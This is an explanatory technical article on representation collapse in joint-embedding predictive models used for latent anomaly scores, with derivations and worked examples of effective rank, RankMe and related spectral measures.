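# Dimensional collapse and effective rank as checks on latent anomaly signals

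## What a latent surprise score is and what collapse means

A latent surprise score is the distance between a model's prediction of the next moment and what then happened, both represented as embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from an image, a video clip or a set of sensor readings. Engineers use the score to look for anomalies because a model trained on ordinary events should predict ordinary events well and strange ones badly.

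"Latent" refers to the space of embeddings rather than pixels. A model that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf and speck of sensor noise. An encoder can leave such detail out of its embeddings and keep mostly predictable content. This makes the method attractive, but if training pushes the encoder to leave out too much, everything becomes easy to predict and the score can stay low whatever happens. Researchers call this failure collapse, and it comes in degrees.

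### From a clip to a score

Most of these models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. Joint-embedding training teaches an encoder to produce embeddings that let a second network predict the embedding of one view or moment from that of another, without reconstructing the input. V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, has the three standard parts, described in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). A context encoder f embeds the visible part of the video. A target encoder g produces the embedding of the part that the model has to predict. A predictor p predicts the target embedding from the context embedding.

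During training, the missing part is a set of blocks cut out of the video, and each step adjusts f and p to shrink the gap between prediction and target. The weights of g are a slow-moving average of the weights of f. At test time, the missing part is the later frames of a clip, so f receives the first frames, p predicts the embeddings of the rest, and g computes the embeddings of the frames that the camera recorded.

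Some JEPAs also take an action as input, such as a robot's motor command. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot version of Meta's larger successor to V-JEPA, called V-JEPA 2-AC, which was further trained on only 62 hours of unlabelled robot data. LeWorldModel, a much smaller system by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), also takes actions, and uses a single encoder for both context and target. The original V-JEPA has no action input. This could matter on a moving car, because the whole picture changes when the driver turns the wheel, which may raise the surprise score even though nothing abnormal has happened.

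Put together, the score is

S = d( p( f(context), action ), g(target) )

where d is a distance and the action drops out if the model takes none. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, use almost the same formula, and read S as a measure of how hard the prediction was in the chosen representation. "Surprise" is a convenient name for that quantity.

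*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) applies a small model to 1,322 five-second recordings of traffic, each with the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users at 50 moments. The context encoder turns the first 25 moments into 128 numbers. The predictor uses these to predict the 128 numbers that the target encoder produces from the last 25 moments. The surprise score is the straight-line distance between the predictor's output and the target encoder's.

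Other systems measure the distance differently. V-JEPA uses the absolute differences between coordinates. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) uses the angle between the two embeddings (cosine distance). *Dreamcatcher* (2026) divides the error in each coordinate by an error scale for that coordinate and caps the result, so that a few noisy coordinates cannot dominate. If training shrinks every embedding to half its length, the straight-line score also halves, even though the model can still tell the same inputs apart, while the cosine score doesn't change. A score can therefore only be called low relative to the same model's other scores, and Hristov and colleagues compare raw values only within one model.

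S is appealing as an anomaly signal because it needs no labelled examples of anomalies. On the IntPhys video physics benchmark, V-JEPA gave the higher score to the impossible clip in 98% of matched pairs, with the context length tuned for the best result. In driving, Jaiswal's model gave higher average scores to unprotected turns than to following another car in lane.

### The shape of a cloud of embeddings

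One can see what collapse does by computing the embeddings of a probe set, a fixed set of normal inputs that played no part in training. An embedding with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space, so the whole set forms a cloud of points. In three dimensions, the cloud may be round like a ball, flat like a pancake or thin like a line.

The covariance matrix puts that shape into numbers. For N embeddings z₁ to z_N with mean z̄ it is

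C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

which is a table with d rows and d columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together. Every such matrix has a set of perpendicular axes that fit the cloud, beginning with the direction in which it is longest. The variance along an axis is an eigenvalue of C. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the embedding spectrum. A ball might have the spectrum 4, 4, 4, a pancake 4, 4, 0.01 and a line 4, 0.01, 0.01.

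Checking the variance of each coordinate separately can miss collapse, because the collapsed directions may not line up with the coordinate axes. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line that runs diagonally through three-dimensional space, with a variance of 4 along its length. Each coordinate then has a variance of 4/3, so none appears collapsed. But the three coordinates always vary together, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 4, 0 and 0. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes dimensional collapse as redundancy between the dimensions of the embedding.

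Many papers report singular values instead. If we stack the embeddings as the rows of a table and subtract each column's mean, the table's singular values are proportional to the cloud's lengths along its axes. They relate to the eigenvalues by λ = σ²/N, so the ratio between two eigenvalues is the square of the ratio between the corresponding singular values. The pancake above has a width-to-thickness ratio of 400 in eigenvalues and 20 in singular values. "Singular value spectrum" can also mean the singular values of the covariance matrix, which are identical to its eigenvalues. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) plots these.

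Strict rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is nearly useless for checking embeddings because the pancake with thickness 0.01 has rank 3, the same as the ball, and a little noise gives almost any real cloud full rank. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for embeddings that have full rank but are effectively low-dimensional. Effective rank replaces the strict count with a graded one, computed from how evenly the variance spreads over the axes.

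### Complete, dimensional and conditional collapse

In complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same embedding, or embeddings that differ too little to be useful. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) writes the extreme case as h(x) = c for all x. A prediction loss alone can lead to this outcome, because a predictor that always outputs c is then always right.

Jaiswal deliberately produced a near-complete collapse by retraining the driving model with the target encoder set equal to the context encoder at every step. (LeWorldModel also has a single encoder, but a second term in its loss keeps the embeddings spread out.) From the third pass through the data onwards, the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.998. The gap in average score between the highest- and lowest-scoring types of traffic scene fell from 0.602 to 0.014.

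The ranking of the scenes suffered less than that. Jaiswal measured it by average precision, for which a random ranking scores about the share of positives, here 0.436. The healthy model reached 0.512, the collapsed one 0.475, and a network with random weights 0.489. These differences are small and may be partly noise, and even the healthy model is a weak detector. But a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which can partly survive when the scores are squeezed close together. A tiny spread is therefore a strong warning, but whether the score is still useful has to be measured separately.

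In dimensional collapse, the embeddings differ from each other but vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Jing and colleagues found it even in SimCLR, a method that pulls the embeddings of two altered copies of an image together and pushes those of different images apart. The pushing keeps the embeddings from collapsing to a single point, but it didn't prevent dimensional collapse. On the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, several of the 128 eigenvalues dropped to practically zero.

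A flat cloud of embeddings is not always a fault, because a good encoder may need only a few directions to represent an environment with few degrees of freedom. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel did worse than competing models in TwoRoom, their simplest environment, and suggest that the reason may be that its training forces the embeddings into a round, high-dimensional cloud even when the environment is that simple.

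In conditional collapse, the embeddings form many small, tight clumps that are far apart and scattered in all directions. The cloud as a whole is broad, so its overall spectrum can look healthy, but the embeddings within each clump barely vary. An embedding indicates which category or situation an input belongs to, but hardly anything about which instance it is. Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, documented a severe case in a model trained on the parts of 57,903 scientific papers, such as their methods and results. The type of part accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the trained embeddings, and the paper it came from accounted for 0.39%. This is a problem for an anomaly score because many anomalies are odd instances of a familiar situation, such as one car on the wrong side of the road at an otherwise ordinary junction.

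### What a low score leaves open

A low score on a clip from a car's camera could mean that the road did what the model predicted, or that something odd happened and g gave the odd scene nearly the same embedding as the ordinary one. S cannot distinguish these cases because it contains only a distance between embeddings and no term for how much the scenes differed before encoding. The training loss cannot distinguish them either, because it is the same kind of distance averaged over the training data. Spectral measurements are of interest because they examine the cloud of embeddings instead of the error. The question is whether they can show if a score is low because nothing unusual happened or because the encoder no longer separates odd scenes from ordinary ones.

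Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state is good when it keeps what its use requires and discards what gets in the way, so more information is not always better. This standard is hard to meet in anomaly detection, because the encoder must keep differences that may never have appeared in the training data and that contribute nothing to predicting normal events.

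Discussions of collapse tend to run together three claims of increasing strength:

1. The embeddings are not constant.
2. The embeddings carry information about the input.
3. The score detects a stated kind of anomaly.

If any actions stay the same, a score can detect anomalies only if the embeddings carry information about them, and the embeddings can carry that information only if they vary across a set that includes the anomalies. Neither implication holds in reverse. Rabby and Auer's embeddings were far from constant, but when they used the model's predictions to look up the missing part of a paper among all the others, they did no better than chance. It also matters what the information is about, since those embeddings were very informative about the type of part.

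Pavuluri and colleagues trained a small predictor on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and tested whether its error identified driving clips worth a human reviewer's time. When all clips came from one dataset, the error score had an average precision of 0.29, against 0.24 for chance. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings, reached 0.50, so the embeddings held relevant information that the score did not bring out. An earlier test of the score had given 0.89, but there the interesting clips came mostly from different datasets than the uninteresting ones, and the score largely reflected which dataset a clip came from. The study covers one encoder with one light predictor, and a better predictor might do better. Still, it shows that a successful probe is not evidence enough that the score works, so the score has to be tested directly.

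In the detection claim, the words "a stated kind" matter as much as "detects". When Maes and colleagues made objects jump to random places, LeWorldModel's score rose significantly in all three environments. When they abruptly changed an object's colour, the rise was weaker and not significant. Whether that weaker response counts as a success depends on whether the user cares about colour. The way a system averages its errors also matters. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) used a V-JEPA model to score 150 pairs of possible and impossible clips, once over the whole picture and once only where the violation was visible. The two scores picked different clips as impossible in 43 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-picture score correctly picked the impossible clip, although the error at the violation favoured the other one, so even a correct answer may have little to do with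 the anomaly.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ask whether an internal signal that can detect problems adds anything to what is visible from outside. Their monitors use embeddings directly instead of prediction error. For one driving planner, a classifier trained on the embeddings predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.868, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the embeddings brought no clear gain.

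A spectrum most directly tests whether the embeddings are constant. It can also show that they vary in many directions, but not what that variation represents. Even with a healthy spectrum, showing that the detector works takes further argument or tests, because the spectrum is calculated without the predictor p or the distance d, and a probe set of normal inputs contains no anomalies.

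## How partial collapse makes prediction error small

In joint-embedding training, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and the target, so training can reduce the error by improving the predictions or by making the targets easier to predict. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two. In most forecasting, only the first is possible, because the outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster.

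### Why the prediction loss rewards collapse

Complete collapse can reduce the prediction error to zero. Huang (2026) proves in *SJEPA* that, for one family of JEPAs, complete collapse is a global minimum of the training loss if nothing else constrains the embeddings. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that training converges to complete collapse when the encoder and predictor are linear and each step follows the full gradient of the loss.

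Partial collapse has the same cause. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) splits the expected squared error for a given context into two parts:

E‖p − z‖² = ‖p − m‖² + E‖z − m‖²

Here p is the prediction, z is the target embedding, and m is the average of z over everything that could follow this context. A better predictor reduces the first part of the error. The second part is the spread of possible targets. No predictor can reduce it, but an encoder can, by leaving out of z whatever the context doesn't determine. This is why the paper calls collapse a "low-variance escape route".

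A small calculation shows why some directions go before others. Let one coordinate of the embedding be w times some feature of the scene, and let s² be the variance of the part of that feature that the context doesn't determine. With the best possible predictor, this coordinate adds w²s² to the loss. Following the gradient gives

dw/dt = −2s²w, so w(t) = w(0) exp(−2s²t)

Every coordinate shrinks, but the unpredictable ones shrink much faster, so the cloud of embeddings flattens long before it contracts to a point. At t = 1, a feature with s = 1 has lost 86% of its size, and a feature with s = 0.1 has lost 2%.

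Leaving information out is also what makes these models attractive. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, show the benefit and the drawback with artificial data. Each observation had 102 numbers. Two of them moved by a known amount at each step, and the other 100 were fresh random noise. An encoder trained only to make successive embeddings predictable from each other kept little besides the two moving numbers. Its error in predicting the next embedding was about a hundred times lower than that of an encoder trained to reconstruct the observation. Discarding the rest of the observation may be fine for planning, but it could be a serious problem for anomaly detection. If one of the 100 noisy readings froze at a constant value, as a broken sensor's might, such an encoder would hardly register it.

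The loss of information was avoidable. When Scardecchia and Yang trained an encoder on both objectives, it reconstructed the observation nearly as well as the reconstruction-only encoder, and its next-embedding error was almost 50 times lower.

### Two mechanisms in contrastive training

Jing and colleagues gave the first detailed explanation of dimensional collapse in 2021, for contrastive training, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. They found that some of SimCLR's 128 eigenvalues were near zero, then traced this kind of collapse to two mechanisms by studying networks simple enough to analyse.

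The first mechanism is strong augmentation, meaning large random alterations to the copies of each image. For a linear encoder z = Wx, the weights change during training according to

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

where Σ₀ measures how much different inputs differ and Σ₁ how much two copies of the same input differ, both with weights that come from the loss. In directions where inputs differ more than copies do, X is positive and the encoder's weights grow. In directions where the copies differ more, X is negative and the weights decay towards zero. Jing and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 16-dimensional data, adding noise to the copies in eight of the dimensions. When the noise was strong enough, some of the singular values of W vanished. To take an everyday case, if training recolours pictures at random, colour may vary more between copies of one picture than between pictures,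 and the encoder then has a reason to drop it.

The second mechanism needs no strong augmentation, but it does need at least two layers. With z = W₂W₁x, training brings the two weight matrices into alignment, so that each direction has one singular value in each layer, σ₁ and σ₂. These grow as

dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²g and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²g

where g is the strength of X in that direction. If the two are equal, each grows at a rate of gσ³, so a direction that starts at 0.2 initially grows eight times as fast as one that starts at 0.1. The directions that start small fall further and further behind, and the embeddings end up close to low-rank even though X is positive in every direction. No term in the loss asks for this, which is why researchers call it implicit regularisation.

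These derivations assume linear networks and a contrastive loss, so they don't apply directly to JEPAs, which usually have no loss term that pushes the embeddings of different inputs apart.

### Which directions grow in a JEPA

*Drive vs. Decay*, from October 2026, analyses the JEPA loss with a target encoder that slowly follows the context encoder. It works out which directions grow from near the collapsed state, where all encoder weights are nearly zero.

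The idea is easiest to see with a single direction. Let w be the context encoder's weight, w̄ the target encoder's weight and P the number by which the predictor multiplies its input. Let a be the variance of the visible part of the input and c its covariance with the full input. Leaving aside any masking of the target, the weight changes as

dw/dt = Pc w̄ − P²a w

The first term is the drive and the second is the decay. Once w̄ has caught up with w, the ratio of drive to decay is μ = c/(aP). If μ is above 1, the predictions fall short of the targets, and a larger w closes the gap. The target encoder then follows, so the targets grow too and the direction escapes collapse. If μ is below 1, the predictions overshoot, so w shrinks and the targets then shrink too.

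A real embedding has many directions, and each combination of a data direction and a predictor direction has its own μ. The number of directions with μ above 1 limits the rank that can emerge as training leaves the collapsed state. In 810 training runs on tabular data, an estimate of this limit correlated with the observed effective rank (over singular values) at above 0.9 on two datasets and at 0.62 on a third. Because μ is inversely proportional to P, starting the predictor with large weights makes collapse more likely.

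These experiments show that a small prediction error can be misleading. Among the models with linear encoders, the runs with little visible context and large initial predictor weights ended with an average loss of 0.017 and an effective rank of about 4, again calculated from singular values. The runs with much visible context and small initial predictor weights ended with a loss of 0.098 and an effective rank of about 16. The second group had more than five times the loss, but a simple classifier trained on its embeddings reached a normalised accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the first group.

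The proof covers only linear models near the start of training and assumes that the directions don't interact much. For images, the same paper treats its criterion as an empirical prediction and finds that a high effective rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy.

### How training methods oppose collapse

Training with a **stop-gradient and an averaged target** treats the target as fixed when computing an update, so the update can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The target encoder's weights then move a small fraction of the way towards the context encoder's, for example 0.4%. Ponce and colleagues prove that this procedure does not, in general, minimise the original loss, which is why it can settle somewhere other than the collapsed minimum.

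In the shrinking-feature calculation above, stop-gradient removes the shrinking force once the predictor is optimal. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) also finds, in an exactly solvable model, that stop-gradient makes non-collapsed solutions possible. The role of the averaging is less clear. In the linear theory of *Drive vs. Decay*, the averaging speed determines how fast a direction grows or decays, but not whether it grows or decays, so a slow average could merely postpone collapse. The lack of such a delay might explain why Jaiswal's driving model collapsed so quickly once its target encoder copied the context encoder at every step, though nobody has tested this.

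**Variance-covariance penalties.** VICReg, the best-known method of this kind, adds one penalty to the loss when the spread of any coordinate falls below a set floor, and another when two coordinates rise and fall together. The first penalty discourages shrinking, and the second discourages the diagonal-line collapse described earlier, which the first alone would allow.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and compares the values along each with a standard bell curve. Values along a collapsed direction form a narrow spike instead, which raises the loss. In LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues use 1,024 random directions and add the SIGReg loss to the prediction loss with a weight of 0.1. They don't use stop-gradient or an averaged target.

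These methods can make a large difference. In a small-scale ImageNet experiment in *Drive vs. Decay*, adding SIGReg to an image JEPA that already had an averaged target raised its effective rank (over singular values) from 107 to 186 and its classification accuracy from 25.2% to 29.2%. But SIGReg and the variance-covariance penalties act on the shape of the embedding distribution. Neither these methods nor the theorems behind SIGReg specify which features of the scene the embeddings should encode.

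### Shrunken scale and missing directions

Collapse can shrink the embeddings overall or remove particular directions from them. Both affect the surprise score, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose the state of the world is two numbers, x and y, which are independent and each have variance 1 on normal data. The model predicts each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The score is the squared distance between prediction and target. An anomaly shifts y by 5.

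An encoder that keeps both numbers has an expected error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 on normal data. The anomaly adds 5² = 25, which raises the error to 25.02, so it would be detected with any sensible threshold.

An encoder that drops y has an expected error of 0.01 on both normal data and the anomaly, so it can't detect the anomaly. Its training loss is half that of the first encoder.

Suppose an encoder keeps y but multiplies it by 0.01. The shift of 5 becomes 0.05 in the embedding, which adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. The error from x varies between normal inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.014 (√2 × 0.01). If the threshold lets through 95% of normal inputs, this encoder catches only about 5.8% of the anomalies, even though its embedding still contains y. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5%.

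One remedy is to divide the error by the variance of the target. Scardecchia and Yang do this in their artificial-data experiment, so that always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The table shows the error in the two-number world divided by the total variance of the embedding, and includes a fourth encoder that multiplies both numbers by 0.01.

| Encoder | Error, normal | Error, anomaly | Divided by variance, normal | Divided by variance, anomaly |
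|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps x and y | 0.02 | 25.02 | 0.01 | 12.51 |
| Multiplies both by 0.01 | 0.000002 | 0.002502 | 0.01 | 12.51 |
| Drops y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiplies only y by 0.01 | 0.010001 | 0.012501 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |

Division fully corrects the uniform shrinkage. Even without division, uniform shrinkage does little harm if the threshold comes from the same model's scores on normal data, because the anomaly still scores 1,251 times as high as a normal input. It causes problems when someone compares raw errors between models or keeps an old threshold after further training.

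Division does not help detect the encoder that dropped y. All four encoders have a normalised error of 0.01 on normal data, so the normalised error does not show that two of them are nearly or completely insensitive to the anomaly.

The encoder that shrank only y lies in between. Dividing by the total variance doesn't help, because x supplies almost all of it. Dividing each coordinate's error by that coordinate's own variance would turn the 0.0025 back into 25, and whitening does the same for directions that don't line up with the coordinates. Both methods work only if y stands out from noise in the embedding, such as rounding errors, because they magnify that noise too. Neither can recover y if it is missing from the embedding.

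A broad cloud also doesn't guarantee that y is present. Suppose the second coordinate holds (x² − 1)/√2 instead of y. If x follows a bell curve, the two coordinates each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so a variance-covariance penalty would be zero. SIGReg would penalize the second coordinate because it doesn't follow a bell curve, but it wouldn't penalize some other bell-shaped feature of the scene in place of y.

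### What happens when the safeguard is removed

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel without SIGReg on four simulated control tasks: pushing a block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), steering a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). The error in predicting embeddings five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 2 in a million on every task. Success at the tasks also fell.

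| Task | Success with SIGReg | Success without SIGReg |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of the figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, while the healthy Reacher model had five sets, so Min and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. With 50 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The size of the drop on Cube is therefore quite uncertain, but the drop on PushT is far too large to be chance.

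These failures probably occurred because the embeddings had lost information that the planner needed, or because the remaining differences had become small compared with the prediction errors. Uniform shrinkage alone would not explain them. The planner ranks action sequences by how close their final predicted embedding is to the goal embedding, and shrinking every distance by the same factor would not change the ranking. The experiment measured planning, not anomaly detection, but a surprise score depends on the same distances.

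Huang measured both the error and the embeddings in a much smaller system, a simulated pendulum. Each observation consisted of 32 noisy numbers, which the encoder reduced to two. One version had a penalty similar to VICReg's, a second had no such penalty, and a third began with an encoder that gave the same output for every input. The last column of the table shows Huang's average error divided by the total variance.

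| Version | Prediction error | Smallest standard deviation of a coordinate | Total variance | Error divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 | 2.41 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Without penalty | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.014 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Constant from the start | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00004 | below 10⁻⁸ | above 0.07 |

The constant encoder has the lowest raw error of the three, and the healthy one has the highest. Dividing the error by the variance reverses the order. The difference between the first two versions is not decisive, because the healthy model's error varied widely over its three training runs and Huang measured the errors on test data but the variances on training data. Huang also notes that the second version is "not a matched ablation" because it lacked both the penalty and a loss term for longer predictions, so the collapse can't be attributed to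 the missing penalty alone.

In the version without the penalty, the predictor learned only to copy its input. Its normalised error was still far below 1, probably because a pendulum moves very little in a few hundredths of a second, so "no change" is a good prediction. A low normalised error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how the system behaves.

A linear readout could still recover some of the pendulum's state from that version's embeddings, because it can magnify very small differences. Part of the damage was therefore to the embeddings' scale, which effective rank does not measure. Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, so two coordinates that each have a variance of one billionth give an effective rank of 2, the same as if each had a variance of 1. Huang therefore also checked absolute size, and accepted a normally trained model only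 if every coordinate had a standard deviation of at least 0.20 and the total variance was at least 0.10.

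## Computing effective rank and related measures

Effective rank reduces an embedding spectrum to one number that measures how many directions the embeddings use. Researchers compute it in two main ways, whose results can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same embeddings, and some use the name for other measures. A reported effective rank therefore means little without the method used to compute it.

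### The steps

1. Run the encoder on the N inputs of the probe set and stack the embeddings as the rows of a table Z, with N rows and d columns.
2. Decide whether to rescale every row to the same length.
3. Decide whether to centre the data, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column.
4. Decompose the table. A singular value decomposition of Z gives the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … For centred data, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are λᵢ = σᵢ²/N.
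5. Divide either the singular values or the eigenvalues by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1.
6. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, counting 0 ln 0 as 0.
7. Exponentiate. The effective rank is e^H.

The entropy H is higher when the shares are more even. If k shares equal 1/k and the rest are zero, H is ln k and its exponential is k.

In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli defined the measure for any nonzero matrix, using its singular values. They worked in signal processing and wanted a version of rank that changes smoothly, because standard optimisation methods can't minimise a quantity that jumps between whole numbers. They proved that effective rank lies between 1 and the strict rank. It is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the strict rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rotating the matrix or multiplying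 it by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank.

They also interpreted e^H as the average number of significant directions, out of M, in a random vector. Suppose there are R independent random vectors with M coordinates each, whose variances along the axes are proportional to the shares. Multiplying one component from each vector, in every combination, gives M^R products. As R grows, about (e^H)^R terms are enough to approximate all of these products with vanishing error, which corresponds to e^H directions per vector.

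A cloud with an effective rank of 2 may not be a flat disc, as Del Giudice (2020) warns in *Effective Dimensionality*. A disc with eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 has an effective rank of exactly 2, but so does a cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues 6.8, 1, 1, to two decimal places.

### Eigenvalues or singular values

Roy and Vetterli's definition works for any matrix, so one can apply it to the covariance matrix or to the table of embeddings. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the first choice gives the **covariance effective rank**, with shares λᵢ/Σλ. The second gives **RankMe**, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, introduced as a label-free check on self-supervised image models. Its shares are

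pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ + ε

where ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁷, that keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero. It hardly affects the result. Even with a thousand dead directions, it changes RankMe by less than 0.2%.

RankMe differs from the covariance effective rank mainly because it uses singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. For centred data with eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, the eigenvalue shares are 0.971 and three times 0.0097. Their entropy is 0.164, so the covariance effective rank is 1.18. The singular values are in the proportion 10, 1, 1, 1, with shares of 0.769 and three times 0.077. Their entropy is 0.794, so the effective rank over singular values is 2.21. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so on centred data RankMe is never lower than the covariance effective rank, apart from the effect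 of ε.

RankMe's greater sensitivity to weak directions can be misleading if those directions contain only noise. Suppose an encoder with 1,000 coordinates has collapsed to 10 directions with variance 1 each, and the other 990 contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise makes up about 1% of the total variance. The covariance effective rank is 11, close to the true value of 10, but RankMe is 197.

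### Other measures of the same spectrum

The table applies the common measures to the four eigenvalues above. RankMe appears here in its centred form.

| Measure | Formula | Value for 100, 1, 1, 1 | Most sensitive to | Mostly ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (algebraic) rank | number of λᵢ above 0 | 4 | noise and rounding errors | how large the variances are |
| RankMe | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ | 2.21 | large numbers of weak directions | slight unevenness |
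| Covariance effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ | 1.18 | how evenly the main directions share the variance | weak directions, once one direction dominates |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)²/Σλ² | 1.06 | the few largest eigenvalues | the tail |
| Stable rank | Σλ/λ₁ | 1.03 | the largest eigenvalue | how the others divide the rest |
| Components for 95% of variance | smallest k with λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.95 Σλ | 1 | where the running total crosses 95% | changes that don't move the crossing |
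| Power-law exponent α | minus the slope of ln λⱼ against ln j | 3.37 | which eigenvalues the fit includes | departures from a straight line |
| Condition number | σ₁/σₘᵢₙ, using the smallest nonzero value | 10 | the weakest direction | everything in between |

None of these depends on the overall scale of the embeddings or on what any direction represents.

Four of the measures belong to one family, which Del Giudice sets out using a generalised entropy. With pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, the member of order q is

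n_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Order 0 is the strict rank. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the covariance effective rank, order 2 is the participation ratio, and as q grows without limit it approaches the stable rank. A higher order gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, so the count never goes up as q increases. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives one of these inequalities from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

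ln(participation ratio) = −ln Σ pᵢ·pᵢ ≤ −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and order 2 for a cautious lower estimate, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out that such a family can also be built on singular values. RankMe is the order-1 member of that family.

The 95% count depends on an arbitrary threshold. In the four-eigenvalue example, the count is 1 because one component holds 97% of the variance, but a 99% threshold would make it 3. Garrido and colleagues mention another threshold-based count, the number of singular values above σ₁ × max(N, d) × 10⁻⁷. With 25,600 embeddings, that cutoff is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. They preferred the entropy formula because it needs no cutoff.

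Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues observed in *α-ReQ* (2022) that the eigenvalues of many trained networks roughly follow λⱼ ∝ j^(−α). They estimate the exponent α by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. A larger α means a steeper spectrum, so α falls as effective rank rises. The estimate can depend heavily on where the fit begins. In the example, α is 3.37 with all four eigenvalues and 0 without the largest, because the other three are equal.

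The fitting range matters on real models too. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) normally fitted α from the 10th eigenvalue to 90% of the way down the spectrum. On one dataset of flower photographs, the correlation between α and classification accuracy was about +0.3 with this range, but about −0.3 when they stopped the fit halfway down.

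The condition number can mislead in a different way, because it leaves out singular values that are exactly zero. Eigenvalues of 100, 100 and 0.000001 give a condition number of 10,000, which suggests a nearly collapsed direction. If that direction collapses completely, the condition number becomes 1, the best possible value.

Papers also use the name "effective rank" for different measures. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for the 95% count, while Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, list it as another name for stable rank. They also print RankMe's formula without the exponential, which would give 0.79 instead of 2.21 in the four-eigenvalue example. Their printed formula for stable rank lacks a square in the numerator, so halving every embedding value would double the result.

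### Intrinsic dimension

The measures so far treat the cloud of embeddings as an ellipsoid. Intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to specify a point on the surface or curve where the embeddings lie, even if that surface or curve bends. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly around each location in D dimensions, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the probability density Dμ^(−(D+1)), so in high dimensions the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first.

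For N points, the logarithm of the likelihood is N ln D − (D + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives the estimate

D = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Effective rank can be much higher than intrinsic dimension. Suppose an encoder represents a car's position t on a circular track as cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 50t, sin 50t. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere on the track, these 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so their covariance spectrum is flat and the effective rank is 100. Yet the embeddings form a single curve with intrinsic dimension 1, because only t varies.

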